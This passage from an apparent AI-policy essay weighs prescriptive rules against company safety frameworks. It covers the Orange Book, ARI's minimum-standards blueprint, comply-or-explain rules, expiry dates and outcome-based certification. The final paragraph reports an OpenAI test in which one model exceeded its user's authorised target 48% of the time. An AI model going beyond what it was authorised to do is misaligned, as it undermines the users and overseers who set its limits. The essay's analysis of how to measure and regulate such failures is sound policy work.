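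*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* adapted its method from an earlier audit, which had found 148 problems in three digital compliance standards, including requirements that were not specific enough. Neither total shows whether prescriptive or process-based documents are safer, because that would require comparing documents of both kinds with similar scope. The paper does show that a firm should not treat a general guide to AI risk as a substitute for a list of security controls.

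Supporters of detailed standards also have to explain why governments have struggled with them before. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker gives an example from the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at the same time, and defence and intelligence agencies needed to keep classified files from ordinary users. Many experts thought the government should set security standards and test computers against them. Baker considers this approach the closest thing to an answer even now, but "at best a partial success".

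The best-known American attempt was the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that the government and manufacturers invested heavily in meeting the criteria, then largely abandoned both them and the theory of security behind them. The criteria suited large shared computers, but offices were moving to networks of cheap personal ones. Testing a product could also take so long that its maker was selling a newer version by the end.

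This kind of certification would suit a frontier model even less, because a developer may replace the model within months. But the history is stronger evidence against approving a whole product once, using fixed criteria, than against rules in general. If a rule requires two-factor login, for example, an inspector can check for it in minutes and check again after every upgrade.

### Minimum standards for company frameworks

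Several proposals try to combine the two approaches. Under ARI's blueprint, each developer would still write its own frontier safety framework, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for it. The blueprint would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would regularly review the computation threshold, which is already a poor guide to what a model can do.

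Each framework would have to cover five dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- loss of control over a model

The developer would explain how it tests for each of the five dangers, which results would trigger a response, and when it would notify the government. Regulators could add dangers to the list but not remove any of these five. Examiners would also have to report any imminent and severe risk that neither the standards nor the framework covered. That would reduce the chance of a gap like the one at West, where the fertiliser store's plan left out the chemical that exploded.

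Inspectors would check whether a developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. The second check would close the loophole in California, where a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help with the first check but would always leave the second to the government. Examination fees would go through a fund that the regulator runs, which should weaken the incentive that made some PCI DSS scanners lenient.

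ARI also would not let a good inspection protect a developer from lawsuits. By contrast, an Ohio law on ordinary computer security, which Choi (2025) discusses in *NIST's Software UnStandards*, gives legal protection to businesses that implement suitable controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This gives firms a reason to adopt the framework, but it also rewards decoupling if a court looks mainly at their documents.

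Under ARI's plan, the regulator would update the minimum standards on a fixed cycle and could never accept a lower margin of safety than before, though it could relax a technical requirement if the public stayed at least as safe. This would stop companies from quietly weakening their promises, but somebody would have to measure the margin. If a regulator wanted to drop a saturated test, a critic could say that dropping it reduced safety, and neither side could easily prove its case.

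ARI also recommends that developers halt further development or deployment while people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. The disagreements among the researchers in *TASTE* suggest that such disputes could be common. A regulator might then have to choose between stopping developers often and not raising its doubts.

### Explanations, expiry dates and certified results

A comply-or-explain rule would be a looser compromise. The law would name a control, but a developer could use something else if it explained why. For example, the law might require a laboratory trial with novices before a company releases a model with strong biological knowledge. Anthropic found that such trials can take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A developer could give this as its reason for offering a quicker test with tighter safeguards.

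HIPAA's addressable safeguards work much like this, but hospitals keep their explanations on file and officials seldom read them. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator could read every explanation and reject the bad ones. It could also publish the reasons that wouldn't help an attacker, so researchers could challenge them.

Legislators could also give prescriptive requirements expiry dates. A regulator that wanted to review a testing rule before task lengths grew fourfold would have about seven months at the current rate. A rule requiring two people to approve access to model weights could reasonably last five years. Separate dates would let officials spend their time on the rules that become outdated fastest.

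But an expiry date can remove a useful rule by accident. The chemical-plant programme ended because one senator's objection blocked its renewal, not because Congress had decided that the plants were safe. For the technical details, the old rule could stay in force until the regulator replaced or formally withdrew it. ARI instead puts its expiry date on the whole system, which would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would make Congress reconsider whether the system is worthwhile, but it is far too slow to keep a test up to date, because nine years would contain 30 doublings at the current rate.

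Outcome-based certification would specify a result and leave the method open. An assessor would certify, for example, that a model or data centre had withstood hired attackers for eight weeks. Schuett and colleagues suggest something similar for misuse, with standards bodies setting a level of resistance to jailbreaking and developers choosing how to reach it. Developers could then switch to a better technique without waiting for a new rule.

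It is difficult to prove that a failure is rare enough. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its user authorised. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The size of this apparent improvement is uncertain because OpenAI designed the test itself and a score of zero means little without the number of trials. After 100 independent trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. An assessor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in 10,000. Even then, the result would hold only for tasks like those in the test, and the assessor would have to repeat the trials for the next model.
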